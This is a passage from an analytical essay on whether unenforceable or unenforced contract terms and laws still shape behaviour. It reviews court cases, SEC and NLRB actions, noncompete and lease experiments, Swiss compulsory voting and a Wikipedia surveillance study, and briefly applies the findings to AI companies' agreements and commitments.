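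Losing in court may not lead a company to change its forms. *Deterring Unenforceable Terms* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) cites research by Cheng, Guttel and Procaccia on liability waivers, in which customers give up the right to sue over injuries. They found businesses still using the exact waivers that courts had refused to enforce for them. One law firm sent clients a model waiver for children with a note that such waivers "are simply of no validity" but might have psychological value, because some parents would not sue. Wilf-Townsend doesn't assume that most drafters are so calculating; a company operating in many states may use one form everywhere because that is easier.

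### Proposals to penalize drafters

Wilf-Townsend proposes penalizing companies for merely including an unenforceable term in a contract. The penalty would apply to standard contracts that a company offers to many people, and only to terms that were clearly unenforceable when the company used them. A company's lawyer can check a form once, which takes far less effort than having each of the thousands of people who sign it learn that a term can be void, look up the law and apply it.

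Cheng, Guttel and Procaccia prefer to punish companies when a void waiver comes up in a lawsuit. If three people each suffer $10,000 in injuries and the waiver discourages two of them from suing, the court would award the third $10,000 in compensation and $20,000 in punitive damages, so that the company pays for all the harm.

This requires knowing how many people the waiver deterred. Hospital records might help count injured skiers, but there is no such record of employees who never looked for another job. The punitive damages may also be unconstitutionally large when lawsuits are rare. If only one person in 100 sued, the court would have to award $990,000 in punitive damages on top of $10,000 in compensation, and the Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards of ten times the compensation or more will be constitutional. Many contracts also send disputes to private arbitration, so a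 court may never see the waiver. Wilf-Townsend therefore prefers a fixed penalty based on the number of contracts, which public officials could enforce without finding anyone who was harmed.

The strongest objection to this penalty is that companies would have to pay to review all their contract terms, even though many void terms do no damage. Most people never read their contracts, and most contracts never lead to a dispute. A large fixed penalty could also attract lawsuits over trivial errors.

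Wilf-Townsend accepts much of this, so the proposal covers only clearly unenforceable terms. But that limit could let too many companies off. Victims of police misconduct face a similar test. They can usually win damages from an officer only for breaking "clearly established" law, and judges have often found that the law was not clear enough. Judges could easily find the same about a confidentiality clause that is valid for trade secrets but void for reports of crime.

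Another approach is to discipline the lawyers. A committee of the California bar considered an ethics opinion that would have stopped lawyers from recommending terms they knew to be illegal, but decided not to issue it. Even with such an opinion, a lawyer could probably tell a client that a term was void and carried no penalty, and let the client conclude that there was no risk in including it.

*Defeating the Empire of Forms* (Hoffman, 2023) goes much further, proposing to make low-stakes written form contracts with consumers and employees entirely unenforceable. Companies might then stop writing them. But if people obey void terms because they don't know the law, they might obey void contracts for the same reason.

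Some states already penalize the use of illegal clauses. In Maine, a company that uses an illegal noncompete faces a fine of at least $5,000, and in Washington State a worker can recover $5,000 plus any actual losses. A model law for landlords and tenants gives a tenant up to three months' rent if the landlord deliberately used a term he knew was prohibited. Few states have adopted that law, and most of those left out the payment.

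### When the wording is the violation

In two cases that Wilf-Townsend discusses, courts treated an unenforced term as deceptive in itself. A California mobile home park argued in 1979 that its unlawful rules did no harm because it had never tried to enforce them. The California Supreme Court disagreed because tenants who had to sign the rules would probably believe that the park could enforce them. In 1985 the highest court of Massachusetts reasoned similarly about leases that disclaimed the landlord's duty to keep a home fit to live in. It observed that the average tenant would not know about the court decision that made the disclaimer void.

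But in 2009 the California court ruled against customers of the phone company Sprint, who had sued over unfair terms that Sprint had not used against them. The customers had to show damage, and the court held that the presence of such terms was not damage. The state officials who brought the mobile home case did not have to show damage. In California, a public official may therefore be able to challenge a dormant term when the people who signed it cannot.

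The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, has gone furthest in this direction. Its Rule 21F-17 forbids any action to impede someone from reporting a possible securities violation to its staff, including "enforcing, or threatening to enforce" a confidentiality agreement. KBR, an engineering company in Houston, had witnesses in its internal investigations sign a form that barred them from discussing their interviews without the legal department's permission and warned that they could be fired for doing so. In its order *In the Matter of KBR, Inc.* (2015), the SEC said it knew of no one the form had kept from contacting its staff, and of no attempt by KBR to enforce it. The SEC still found a violation because, in its view, the language itself impeded reporting.

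KBR settled without admitting or denying the findings. It paid $130,000, added a sentence saying employees could report to any government agency without permission, and agreed to try to contact everyone in the United States who had signed the form since August 2011. The last step may have been the most useful, because changing a form doesn't help people who signed the old one. In *Companies Cannot Stifle Whistleblowers in Confidentiality Agreements* (2015), the SEC urged other employers to amend agreements that "in word or effect" stopped people from reporting.

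KBR said the SEC knew of no enforcement because there had never been any. The outcome surprised lawyers. WilmerHale's *SEC Applies Whistleblower Interference Rule to Corporate Confidentiality Requirement* argues that an action "to impede" must have that purpose, and that the SEC had no evidence of such a purpose and applied a weaker test based on effects. Even that test was applied oddly, since the SEC did not identify anyone the form had affected. In the SEC's defense, its staff would not have heard from an employee whom the form had frightened into silence.

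Rule 21F-17 is still in use, and whistleblowers have invoked it in a complaint about OpenAI's agreements. In May 2026, the SEC announced a settlement with the shoe retailer Foot Locker, its first under the rule since January 2025 and its first under current chairman Paul Atkins. About 148 departing executives and employees had signed agreements that allowed them to report to the SEC but made them give up any reward for doing so. The SEC again said, in *In re Foot Locker* (2026), that it knew of no case where the waiver was enforced and of nobody who had declined to report. Foot Locker had begun removing the waiver before the SEC contacted it.

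Foot Locker's waiver reduced the reward for reporting, whereas KBR's form threatened punishment. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in large cases, so someone whose report led to a $10 million penalty could lose $1 million to $3 million by honoring the waiver. She might stay silent even if she didn't fear punishment.

Foot Locker paid $148,000, which Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026) calculates as $1,000 per agreement. At that rate, a company that would lose $10 million from a single report breaks even if the waiver stops one report for every 10,000 people who sign, even if the SEC finds every waiver. Legal fees and bad publicity add to the cost, but the penalty alone would not deter a company that thought its waiver worked.

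No court has decided whether the SEC is right about the effect of such language, because every company it has accused has settled, as Troutman's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026) points out. For Foot Locker, a trial would probably have cost more than the penalty. Larger companies have also settled, including J.P. Morgan Securities, which paid $18 million in 2024.

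For decades, the SEC itself settled only with defendants who promised not to deny its allegations in public. It has dropped that policy and said it will not enforce the promises in existing settlements. Bressler's *SEC Ungags Respondents* concludes that those defendants may now speak freely, "presumably for at least the next two years". After that, defendants who want to deny an allegation have to guess whether a future commission will enforce the promises.

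The National Labor Relations Board, which protects employees' right to organize and to act together over working conditions, took a similar approach to severance agreements in *McLaren Macomb* (2023). A Michigan hospital had permanently furloughed 11 workers and offered them severance pay if they promised not to disparage it or disclose the agreement's terms. All 11 signed. The board held that the hospital broke the law just by offering the agreement, because its terms had a reasonable tendency to interfere with employees' rights. The board did not need to find that the hospital had enforced the terms or that any worker had felt coerced. It overruled two 2020 decisions that had required it to look at the surrounding circumstances.

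The decision is weaker than the SEC rule. In September 2024, a federal appeals court upheld the order against the hospital but took no position on the new approach, because the hospital would have lost under the old one too. In February 2025, the board's acting general counsel, William Cowen, withdrew his predecessor's guidance on applying the decision. Only the board or a court could overturn the decision itself, but Cowen's office chooses which complaints to pursue, so the decision could go unenforced. The decision also does not protect most managers and supervisors, who may know the most about a company's problems.

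### Laws that nobody enforces

Courts tend to be less willing to hear a challenge to a law that officials have not enforced. Federal courts decide only live disputes, so a person who wants to challenge a criminal law before breaking it must usually show a credible threat of enforcement. In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), an anti-abortion group challenged an Ohio law against false statements in election campaigns. The Supreme Court let the case proceed, partly because a state panel had already found probable cause against the group and handled 20 to 80 false-statement complaints a year.

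The best-known example is *Poe v. Ullman* (1961). Connecticut had banned the use of contraceptives in 1879, and married patients and their doctor, C. Lee Buxton, asked the Supreme Court to strike down the ban. The justices knew of only one prosecution, a test case the state had dropped after its highest court upheld the law in 1940. Drugstores sold contraceptives openly. Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing for four justices, refused to rule on what he called "harmless, empty shadows". Justice William O. Douglas, dissenting, asked whether the doctor and his patients were supposed to defy the law and go to prison, or break it in secret and hope nobody noticed.

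Justice William Brennan gave Frankfurter the fifth vote, but he did so because he thought the real dispute was about birth control clinics. The state had stopped clinics before, and they had closed after the 1940 decision. The law therefore had a large effect on people who relied on a clinic, but little visible effect on couples who could buy contraceptives at a drugstore. In November 1961, Buxton and Estelle Griswold opened a clinic in New Haven to test the law. The police arrested them within days, a court fined them $100 each, and in 1965 the Supreme Court struck down the ban.

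Frankfurter and the SEC drew opposite conclusions about behavior from an almost empty enforcement record. Frankfurter assumed that people ignore a law the police ignore, while the SEC assumed that people obey a threatening form. Neither had measured what people did. Their tasks also differed, since a regulator can reasonably forbid wording that might silence someone, while a federal judge needs a plaintiff with a real dispute. Legal decisions are therefore good evidence of what officials believe about dormant provisions and of the consequences a company may face for writing them, but poor evidence of how many people those provisions restrain. They also come from an unusual sample, because each case needed someone bold enough to sue or complain, and the thousands of people Blake had in mind did neither.

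Under the doctrine of desuetude, a law that nobody has enforced for generations can lapse. Scottish courts accept the doctrine for some old statutes, but American courts almost always reject it. West Virginia is an exception. Since 1992, its courts have been able to refuse to apply a criminal law if people have openly broken it for a long time, officials have conspicuously declined to enforce it, and the conduct is wrong only because the law forbids it.

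Elsewhere, officials can usually revive a forgotten law. In 1872 and 1873, the local legislature in Washington, D.C., required restaurants to serve customers regardless of race. Officials stopped enforcing these laws, and restaurants turned Black customers away for decades. In 1950, Thompson's restaurant refused to serve the civil rights activist Mary Church Terrell and her companions, and the city prosecuted it under the old laws. The Supreme Court ruled on June 8, 1953, that the laws were still in force despite their long disuse. Four days later, Terrell went back to Thompson's, and the staff served her.

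## Experiments on unenforceable and unenforced rules

Justice Frankfurter and the SEC were both guessing how people behave under a rule that nobody enforces. An experimenter can test such guesses by randomly assigning who gets the rule and using the people without it to estimate the missing v₀. Such experiments usually sacrifice realism, because few companies let researchers randomize their contracts and few participants have much to lose.

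### Tenants and a void lease term

Furth-Matzkin (2019), in *The Harmful Effects of Unenforceable Contract Terms*, ran three experiments with residents of Massachusetts, where void terms are common in leases. In the first, 397 people recruited online imagined renting an apartment in Boston and signed one of three leases, assigned at random. In one lease, the landlord accepted liability for damage caused by negligence. In another, the landlord disclaimed that liability, which Massachusetts law does not allow. The third had a term about keys and locks instead. Participants then read that the landlord had ignored a leaking roof for two months and that rain had damaged their television, which would cost $200 to repair.

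The landlord owed them the money whichever lease they had signed. Of those whose lease contained the void disclaimer, 23 percent said they would pay for the repair themselves without contacting the landlord. So did 16 percent of those whose lease did not mention liability and 2 percent of those whose landlord accepted liability in the lease.

The gap between 23 and 2 percent overstates the void term's harm, because the lease that accepted liability also informed tenants of their rights. The lease that didn't mention liability is a better baseline. The rate was 7 points higher with the void term than with that lease, but with only about 130 people in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

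The effect on beliefs was much larger. In the second experiment, 105 people had to say whether the landlord must pay for the television. They could look up anything and would earn a $2 bonus for the right answer. Of those whose lease contained the void term, 32 percent got it right, compared with 72 percent of those whose lease did not cover the issue.

People with the void term were also less likely to search the web (57 percent did, compared with 91 percent of those with the silent lease). Among those who searched, 52 percent of the void-term group reached the right answer, compared with 73 percent of the silent-lease group. Participants chose whether to search, and most searchers spent ten minutes or less, so these figures don't measure how much a serious search would help. But they suggest that false beliefs about contracts last partly because people who trust the contract see no need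 to look up the law.

For the third experiment, Furth-Matzkin recruited 405 people and told some of them, again chosen at random, that landlords must make such repairs and cannot disclaim liability for negligence.

| Lease | Would pay for the repair: not told the law | Told the law | Expected to win in court: not told the law | Told the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts liability | 3% | 2% | 75% | 88% |
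| Silent | 13% | 3% | 52% | 82% |
| Void disclaimer | 22% | 5% | 25% | 74% |

One clear statement of the law almost eliminated the effect of the void term. It also helped people whose lease did not address the issue, many of whom had not known their rights either.

All three experiments asked people about an imaginary landlord. A real tenant might worry about having to move, and would seldom be told plainly what the law is just before deciding what to do. Furth-Matzkin also cites work by the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, in which participants showed little willingness to go to court over a clause even when asked to assume it was legally questionable.

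### Workers who learn the law

Employees are just as badly informed about noncompetes. Prescott and Starr (2024), in *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability*, found that employees tend to believe even clearly unenforceable noncompetes are enforceable, including their own. About 75 percent of employees in states that enforce noncompetes believed they were enforceable, compared with about 70 percent in states that do not, according to Daniel Barnhizer, who reviewed a version of the study for Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss recent scholarship. Changing the law therefore seems to have little effect on what employees believe.

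The mistake tends to persist. Employees who wrongly thought noncompetes were enforceable put less effort into looking for jobs at competitors, who might have corrected them. Employers also helped sustain the belief. Among employees with an offer from a competitor, 71 percent of those with an unenforceable noncompete had received a reminder from their employer, compared with about a third of similar employees whose noncompetes were enforceable. Employers may have used reminders because courts would not enforce the agreements. These are survey answers, though, and companies that send reminders may differ in other ways from those that don't.

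Prescott and Starr then ran an experiment in which they told employees whether their noncompete was enforceable. The information changed what employees believed and what they expected to do. But employees who learned that their noncompete was unenforceable still considered it when deciding whether to take a new job.

This result looks weaker than the one for tenants, partly because the two studies measured different things. Tenants counted as affected only if they would give up without a phone call, while workers counted if the noncompete played any part in their decision, which a clause can do without often being decisive.

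An informed worker also has good reasons to hesitate. In the earlier example, learning the law lowers x, the chance of a mistaken ruling, but doesn't change the legal bill or M, the discomfort of breaking a promise. So legislators who declare a term void, or even write to everyone who signed it, should not expect people to act as if it had never existed. However, Prescott and Starr measured what workers said they would do, and some who named the noncompete as a factor might have taken the job anyway.

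### Fourteen thousand job offers

The most realistic experiment is in *Clause and Effect* by Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr (2026). They worked with two investment firms, which they call Firm A and Firm B. In 2023, Firm A offered short-term work to 13,851 freelance recruiters. The recruiters would review eight résumés and be paid for up to one hour, at either $25 or $60 an hour.

The experiment randomized both the wage and the contract. Some contracts had no noncompete. Others had one on page 7, its usual place in Firm A's contracts, and the offer did not mention it. The rest had it on the first page, the offer mentioned it, and the recruiter had to sign it separately. The clause was extremely broad for an hour's work. For six months, it barred the recruiter from engaging in any competing business in the United States, including in finance, technology, healthcare or publishing. Every contract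 also had a confidentiality agreement.

Firm A had promised the researchers that it would never enforce either restriction, and the researchers never told the firm who had broken them, so the actual chance of enforcement was zero. Recruiters could judge that chance only from the contract and the firm's messages.

Most recruiters did not read much of the contract. Half of the recruiters who opened a contract with the noncompete on page 7 spent 2.6 seconds or less on that page. The prominent version of the noncompete reduced signing by 15 percent, and Firm A would have had to pay about $15 more an hour to offset that drop. The prominent version also deterred recruiters with high asking rates more than those with low ones, so a company that is open about its restrictions may lose some of its better candidates.

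Firm B offered recruiters work finding candidates for a similar vacancy, on average 26 days after they finished the task. About four weeks later, Firm A reminded its former recruiters of their obligations, and Firm B then restated its interest. The researchers had also asked a panel of experts to forecast the results, after telling them how many recruiters without a noncompete joined Firm B.

| Contract with Firm A | Working for Firm B before the reminder | Experts' forecast | Working for Firm B after the reminder | Experts' forecast |
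|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noncompete | 64% | (given) | 39% | (given) |
| Noncompete on page 7 | 66% | 48% | 17% | 21% |
| Prominent noncompete | 69% | 36% | 27% | 18% |

The noncompete had no detectable effect on whether recruiters joined Firm B before the reminder, but it had a large effect afterward. The table covers only people who had worked for Firm A, and the prominent clause had already deterred some recruiters from working there. After adjusting for this, Cowgill and colleagues estimate that signing reduced the share working for Firm B by 20 percentage points when the noncompete was on page 7 and by 12 percentage points when it was prominent. To offset the page 7 clause, Firm B would have had to add about $50 an hour, more than its average wage offer.

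The researchers also compared everyone who received an offer from Firm A, whether or not they accepted it. After the reminder, the share working for Firm B was 52 percent lower among those offered the page 7 clause than among those offered no noncompete, and 36 percent lower among those offered the prominent clause. An earlier version of the paper gave a range of 30 to 57 percent. Cowgill and colleagues describe these figures as the increase from removing a noncompete, but they calculate them relative to the group without one. Measured from the groups with a noncompete, reductions of 36 and 52 percent correspond to increases of roughly 56 and 108 percent.

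### What the reminder did

Inattention explains part of this pattern. Recruiters who never saw page 7 could not fear its terms until they learned of them from the reminder. Among 314 recruiters who had signed without opening that page, those with a noncompete were about as likely as the others to join Firm B before the reminder. Afterward, they were 12 percentage points less likely to join, with a margin of error of about 12 points.

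But inattention cannot explain the behavior of the recruiters who had signed the prominent noncompete separately. They knew about the clause, yet before the reminder they joined Firm B as readily as anyone else. Some may have forgotten it within a few weeks. Others probably took the reminder as a sign that Firm A cared about the clause and might enforce it, which would raise q, their subjective enforcement probability. The researchers themselves cite both inattention and uncertainty about enforcement.

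The experiment can't fully separate the two, because Firm A reminded everyone of whatever they had signed. The share working for Firm B also fell among recruiters with no noncompete, so some of the decline would have happened anyway, but the reminder changed the gap between the groups.

People who had signed the prominent clause were also more willing to break it than those who had signed the page 7 version, probably because recruiters who took noncompetes seriously turned down the job when they saw one, leaving a group that did not expect Firm A to enforce it. Laws that require employers to disclose noncompetes early let worried workers refuse, but they may leave companies with the workers who are least likely to comply.

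The researchers found no meaningful difference between recruiters in states that enforce noncompetes and those in states that do not. That fits with how little employees know about the law. The comparison is not a clean test, however, because every contract had a clause applying the law of Florida, which enforces noncompetes.

Companies usually defend noncompetes as a way to protect secrets, so the researchers tested whether the clause deterred recruiters from passing Firm A's résumés to Firm B. They had altered the résumés slightly so that they could recognize them. Only about 4 percent of recruiters without a noncompete passed them on before the reminder. The clause made no detectable difference to these leaks before or after the reminder, although in this setting it did discourage ordinary work.

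Cowgill and colleagues suggest that confidentiality agreements can protect secrets without a noncompete. They may be right, but every recruiter had signed a confidentiality agreement, so nobody knows how many would have shared résumés without one. The experts had expected 38 percent of recruiters without a noncompete to share résumés. The confidentiality agreement may have been a very effective dormant provision, or recruiters may not share other people's résumés even without one.

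Firm A released a randomly chosen group of recruiters from the noncompete about three months early. They were 20 percent more likely to apply for a competitor's job opening than those it had not yet released. Expected-cost theory predicts such a quick response to repeal. A release may also work better than teaching employees the law, because it comes from the only party who could have enforced the term, and it frees the employee from her promise as well as from the threat of enforcement.

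The main weakness is that little was at stake, since recruiters gave up only a small freelance job, not a career. Firm B also sought out people who had worked for a competitor, which the wary rivals Blake described would not do, so a noncompete may restrict workers more than this experiment suggests.

### Weak rules in the laboratory

None of these studies isolates a rule's effect on people who know that the penalty is too small to matter. Economists have tested for this effect with public goods games. Suppose three players have 20 tokens each, and every token a player puts into a common pot pays half a token to each of the three. Giving a token costs the giver half a token and earns the group one and a half. If everyone gives everything, each player ends up with 30 tokens, but a player who keeps all 20 while the others give gets 40. Because keeping all 20 gains a player 10 tokens, a fine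 of 4 would not deter a selfish player, but a fine of 14 would.

In 2006, Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld reported an experiment comparing no penalty, a mild penalty and a severe one. The mild penalty did little to increase contributions when the experimenters imposed it, but contributions were much higher when the players voted for it themselves. Voting for the rule led players to expect others to contribute, and players who expected this tended to contribute too.

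Groups that vote for a rule may cooperate more because they contain more cooperative people. Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman controlled for this in 2010 by having a computer sometimes override the vote at random. They found that a rule increased cooperation more when the players had chosen it than when the computer had imposed it.

In a 2008 experiment, Roberto Galbiati and Pietro Vertova studied the effect of obligations separately from that of incentives. They told players the minimum expected contribution and varied it while keeping the financial reward for giving an extra token the same. Players contributed more on average when the stated minimum was higher. The effect faded as contributions declined over repeated rounds, and raising the minimum partway through revived them only for a while. This suggests that rules meant to lie dormant for years may lose their influence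 before anyone needs them.

Richard McAdams and Janice Nadler tested the focal point theory in 2005 with a game of hawk and dove, in which each player, like the drivers at the crossing, wants to go first but would rather yield than collide. A message pointing to one of the two peaceful outcomes made that outcome more common, even though it changed nobody's payoff and one player would have preferred the other outcome. The message had this effect even when players could see that a spinner had picked it at random. Messages from another participant had a significantly stronger effect than the spinner's only if that participant had earned the role.

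These games show that a rule can change behavior without a penalty large enough to deter anyone. However, the participants played for small sums in sessions that ended the same day. The mild penalties were also real, so the rules were more weak than dormant.

### Developers and a code of ethics

The closest of these experiments to the daily work of a technology company found that a code of ethics had no observable effect on decisions. In 2018, Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave 11 short ethical dilemmas to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. They told some participants to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computing, and compared their decisions with those of a control group.

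The study had 168 participants, so it could have missed a small effect. Participants may also have known what the code would recommend without reading it, in which case the control group was already following it. The experiment also didn't involve anyone's job, colleagues or deadlines. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that publishing a set of principles will change how a company's engineers behave. The code carried no penalty and, unlike the vote in Tyran and Feld's game, gave participants little reason to think that others would act differently.

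### From recruiters to AI companies

Inattention probably matters less for staff at a leading AI company, who can afford better advice than a freelance recruiter can. Many would ask a lawyer before signing an agreement that put their equity at risk. Expertise alone doesn't prevent inattention, since the recruiters worked in hiring and still skipped the page. A lawyer can also correct a false belief about the law, but the workers in Prescott and Starr's experiment remained cautious even after learning the law. A lawyer can rarely promise that a company won't sue.

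AI staff also have far more at stake, which could make the effect larger or smaller, depending on what they would gain by breaking the rule. An engineer who leaves for a rival may gain millions of dollars and decide that breaking a doubtful noncompete is worth the risk. Someone who criticizes a former employer usually gains little money and could lose equity. The noncompete experiments may therefore overstate how well a dormant term would stop AI engineers from changing jobs and understate how well it would keep them quiet. No experiment has tested this with equity worth $1.5 million, and an ethics board would be unlikely to approve one.

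The recruiters worked separately, and experiments on isolated individuals do not capture the effect of word of mouth. AI researchers talk to each other, and many know people who have left the same company, so news of an unpunished breach or a threatening letter would spread.

Customers under acceptable-use terms are more like the recruiters. Many have no lawyer and accept the long terms without reading them. A warning at the moment of misuse might therefore do more than the terms themselves, at least with customers who want to keep their accounts. It would probably do less to stop a determined criminal, who may expect a ban and have another account ready.

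These findings are hardest to apply to rules that companies impose on themselves. A company's lawyers won't overlook its safety policy the way a recruiter overlooks page 7, although its engineers might. Tyran and Feld's players obeyed a mild rule better when they had chosen it, but they were choosing a rule for the whole group, and it worked because it led each of them to expect the others to cooperate. That is closer to an agreement among several AI companies than to a pause commitment by one, which gives the company no assurance about its rivals. An experiment on pause commitments would also have to let players repeal their rule just before it began to cost them money.

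## Surveys and observational studies of workers, tenants and firms

Surveys and public records cover people with careers, homes or bonuses at stake, which experiments seldom do. But employers, landlords and legislatures chose whom each rule applied to, usually for their own reasons. People under a rule may therefore differ from everyone else in ways unrelated to the rule, a problem researchers call selection.

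### Workers with noncompetes

*The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) used a nationally representative survey of 11,500 people in the American labor force. Workers with a noncompete changed jobs less often than workers without one, and those who did move were more likely to join a company that didn't compete with their old employer. Both patterns appeared in states that enforce noncompetes and in states that do not.

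Employers also seem to pay little attention to whether a court would enforce a noncompete. Starr (2019), in *Written Testimony for the Senate Committee on Small Business and Entrepreneurship*, estimated that about one in five private-sector workers had one in 2014, compared with 19 percent in the states that do not enforce them. Ten percent of workers said they had negotiated over the clause, and 86 percent said their employer had promised them nothing for signing it.

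The pattern does not establish that noncompetes hold workers back where they are void, because it would also appear if the clause did nothing and employers mostly gave it to people who were going to stay anyway. Suppose that each year 10 percent of contented workers and 30 percent of discontented ones leave their jobs. If 70 percent of workers with noncompetes are contented, but only 30 percent of those without, then 16 percent of workers with noncompetes will leave, compared with 24 percent of the others. The clause would appear to cut departures by a third even though it had no effect.

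Research on pay suggests that selection can reverse a result. Two studies found that workers with noncompetes earn more than others, though neither could establish whether the clause or something else about the workers or their employers was responsible. But when states banned noncompetes, pay rose. Starr told the Senate that hourly wages in Oregon rose by up to 6 percent in the five years after a 2008 ban for low-wage workers. After Hawaii banned noncompetes for technology workers in 2015, newly hired workers' earnings rose by 4 percent. Companies probably ask for noncompetes more often in jobs that already pay well.

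Starr and colleagues found no evidence that workers with noncompetes searched less, attracted fewer recruiters or received fewer offers. The gap in job changes arose when workers decided whether to accept an offer. Workers with noncompetes often named the clause as an important reason for turning down an offer from a competitor, even in states that would not enforce it. Their beliefs about the chance of a lawsuit or of a court enforcing the clause helped predict whether they gave this reason, as expected-cost theory implies.

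These answers are better evidence than the gap, because someone who stayed because she liked her job would have had no need to mention the noncompete. However, people do not always know or report their real reasons, and some may cite a noncompete as a polite excuse. The finding on offers counts against Harlan Blake's suggestion that rival companies hold back, at least as a general rule, although a recruiter may not learn about the clause until after making an offer.

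The employers' reminders described earlier may be part of the explanation. But an employer may send a reminder because it has heard that a worker is about to leave, so simply comparing reminded workers with others would confuse the effect of the reminder with the reason for sending it.

### Why bans still matter

Hourly workers in Oregon changed jobs 12 to 18 percent more often after the state's noncompete ban, and technology workers in Hawaii 11 percent more often after theirs. The bans should have changed little if workers obey void clauses anyway. These averages include all the workers the bans covered, even those who had never signed a noncompete. If a fifth of Oregon's hourly workers had one, and only they responded, they would have had to change jobs 60 to 90 percent more often to produce the average.

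A response that large is hard to believe, so the bans probably helped other workers too. Starr described research with Justin Frake and Rajshree Agarwal on industries where noncompetes were common and the state's courts enforced them vigorously. Wages and mobility were lower there even for workers without a noncompete. This may be because companies find it harder to fill vacancies when many potential recruits cannot move, so fewer businesses start and fewer jobs open up.

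A new ban also gets publicity, whereas few workers in California are likely to have heard its much older rule announced. Employers have lawyers to tell them about a change in the law, even if their workers never hear of it. So a state's law can substantially affect the job market while making little difference to how individual workers read their contracts.

### Tenants and their leases

Void terms are common in real leases, which makes the experiments on tenants more relevant. *On the Unexpected Use of Unenforceable Contract Terms* (Furth-Matzkin, 2017) compared 70 leases from Greater Boston with Massachusetts law. Landlords often included clearly invalid terms and others that were misleading, and they regularly omitted most of the rights the law guarantees tenants.

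Furth-Matzkin also surveyed 279 tenants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In a dispute, tenants tended to assume that the lease was enforceable and to give up valid claims. *On the Surprising Use of Unenforceable Clauses in Consumer Contracts*, a working version of the study, describes this evidence as preliminary. The randomized experiments published in 2019 are a stronger test of the same idea.

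Seventy leases from one city are too few to show exactly how common void terms are, since even with a random sample of that size, an estimate near 50 percent could easily be off by 12 points in either direction. In *Leases as Forms*, Hoffman and Strezhnev (2021) studied about 170,000 leases that landlords had filed in Philadelphia eviction cases between 2005 and 2019. These too were very likely to contain unenforceable terms, and they became much more favorable to landlords over time. Landlords who go to court may write harsher leases than others, so the sample could exaggerate how common void terms are in the city as a whole. This bias is less likely to explain the trend, unless the kind of landlord who sues also changed.

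Neither collection of leases shows how many tenants paid for repairs that their landlords owed them, because a tenant who believes the lease and pays a plumber leaves no record of a dispute. The leases suggest that landlords, or whoever drafts their forms, expect to lose little by including void terms.

### Repealing a one-franc fine

Switzerland provides a rare test of what happens when a government repeals a rule that carried almost no penalty. In 1951, five of its 26 cantons (regions) fined citizens who did not vote. The fine was usually one franc, less than a dollar. Four of them later abolished both the fine and the legal duty to vote, at different times.

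Funk (2007), in *Is There An Expressive Function of Law?*, found that average turnout fell significantly after Swiss cantons repealed compulsory voting. Funk's 2004 working paper, which covers parliamentary elections from 1951 to 1999, puts the fall at about 10 percentage points, or 6 when more populous cantons are given more weight. Cantons also introduced voting by mail, which had no detectable effect on turnout, even though the trouble it saved voters was worth far more than the one-franc fine for not voting. Funk therefore argues that people had responded to the law's statement that voting was a duty, not to the fine.

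The average conceals large differences between the four cantons:

| Canton | Estimated fall in turnout after repeal | Estimate allowing for the canton's own trend |
|---|---|---|
| Aargau | 18.4 points | 14.3 points |
| St. Gallen | 10.7 points | 0.5 points |
| Thurgau | 7.9 points | 4.2 points |
| Zurich | 1.5 points | a rise of 5.7 points |

In St. Gallen, turnout had already dropped sharply before the repeal, so the canton may have abandoned the duty to vote because people were ignoring it. The second column is also inconclusive, because four repeals provide too little data to separate their effects reliably from local trends. But only Aargau shows a large fall in both columns.

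Before repeal, turnout was around 80 percent in Aargau and 40 to 50 percent in the other three cantons. Funk suggests that a repeal matters most where most people obey the law, which is plausible because someone who never voted cannot stop voting. However, Aargau's repeal came in 1971, the year Swiss women gained the vote in national elections. Suppose that 80 percent of men had been voting in Aargau and 60 percent elsewhere, and 50 percent of the new women voters turned out everywhere. With equal numbers of men and women, turnout would fall by 15 points in Aargau and 5 points elsewhere, even if the repeal had no effect. Funk's method removes changes that all the cantons shared, but it would not remove this difference.

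Schaffhausen, the one canton that kept its fine, is some evidence in Funk's favor. Turnout there stayed comparatively high after women gained the vote, so a legal duty might also have brought Aargau's women to the polls.

The fine was also not quite dormant, because cantons collected it, usually through a yearly bill or with local taxes. People who did not vote therefore got a regular reminder, and the local collector knew who they were. Eight other cantons had a duty to vote with no penalty, which is closer to a dormant provision. Funk did not focus on them, partly because their citizens might have forgotten the duty existed.

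Zurich had raised its fine from one franc to ten before abolishing it. Funk speculates that the higher fine let people feel they had paid for the right to stay home. If so, a modest penalty could weaken a rule that people obey out of duty. But the evidence for this idea comes almost entirely from one canton.

### Wikipedia after the surveillance revelations

*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) reported the fall in Wikipedia traffic described earlier. Penney started with 48 articles matching terrorism-related keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, and tracked their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014.

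The evidence for a lasting chill depends on leaving out the page on Hamas. Penney had a sensible reason to exclude it, since its views soared during the Gaza conflicts of November 2012 and July 2014. With the page included, total views dropped by more than 30 percent in June 2013 but then went on rising. Without it, they dropped by just under 25 percent, and a rise of about 41,000 views a month became a fall of about 26,000. The figure of 68,000 is the size of this reversal, not the monthly fall that followed.

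Surveillance may also explain less of the immediate drop than it appears to. Views of all English Wikipedia pages fell by 15 percent in the same month, leaving about 10 points unexplained. Penney also compared 30 of the more sensitive terrorism articles with articles on domestic security agencies, after removing outliers from both groups. Views fell by 26 percent for the terrorism articles and 19 percent for the security agency articles, leaving 7 points unexplained. A statistical correction for the similarity between one month's traffic and the next changed the drops to 25 and 7 percent, leaving 18 points unexplained.

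The study became evidence when Wikipedia's owner, the Wikimedia Foundation, sued the National Security Agency. The government hired a statistician, Alan Salzberg, to criticize it. In *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019), he pointed out that 35 of the 48 articles had reached their highest monthly views before May 2013. Total views, excluding the article on Hamas, peaked in April and had fallen by May, before Snowden's revelations. Penney's model set the date of any break at June, and when Salzberg changed the date to May, the results showed a break there too. Salzberg also argued that the comparison articles had followed different trends from the start.

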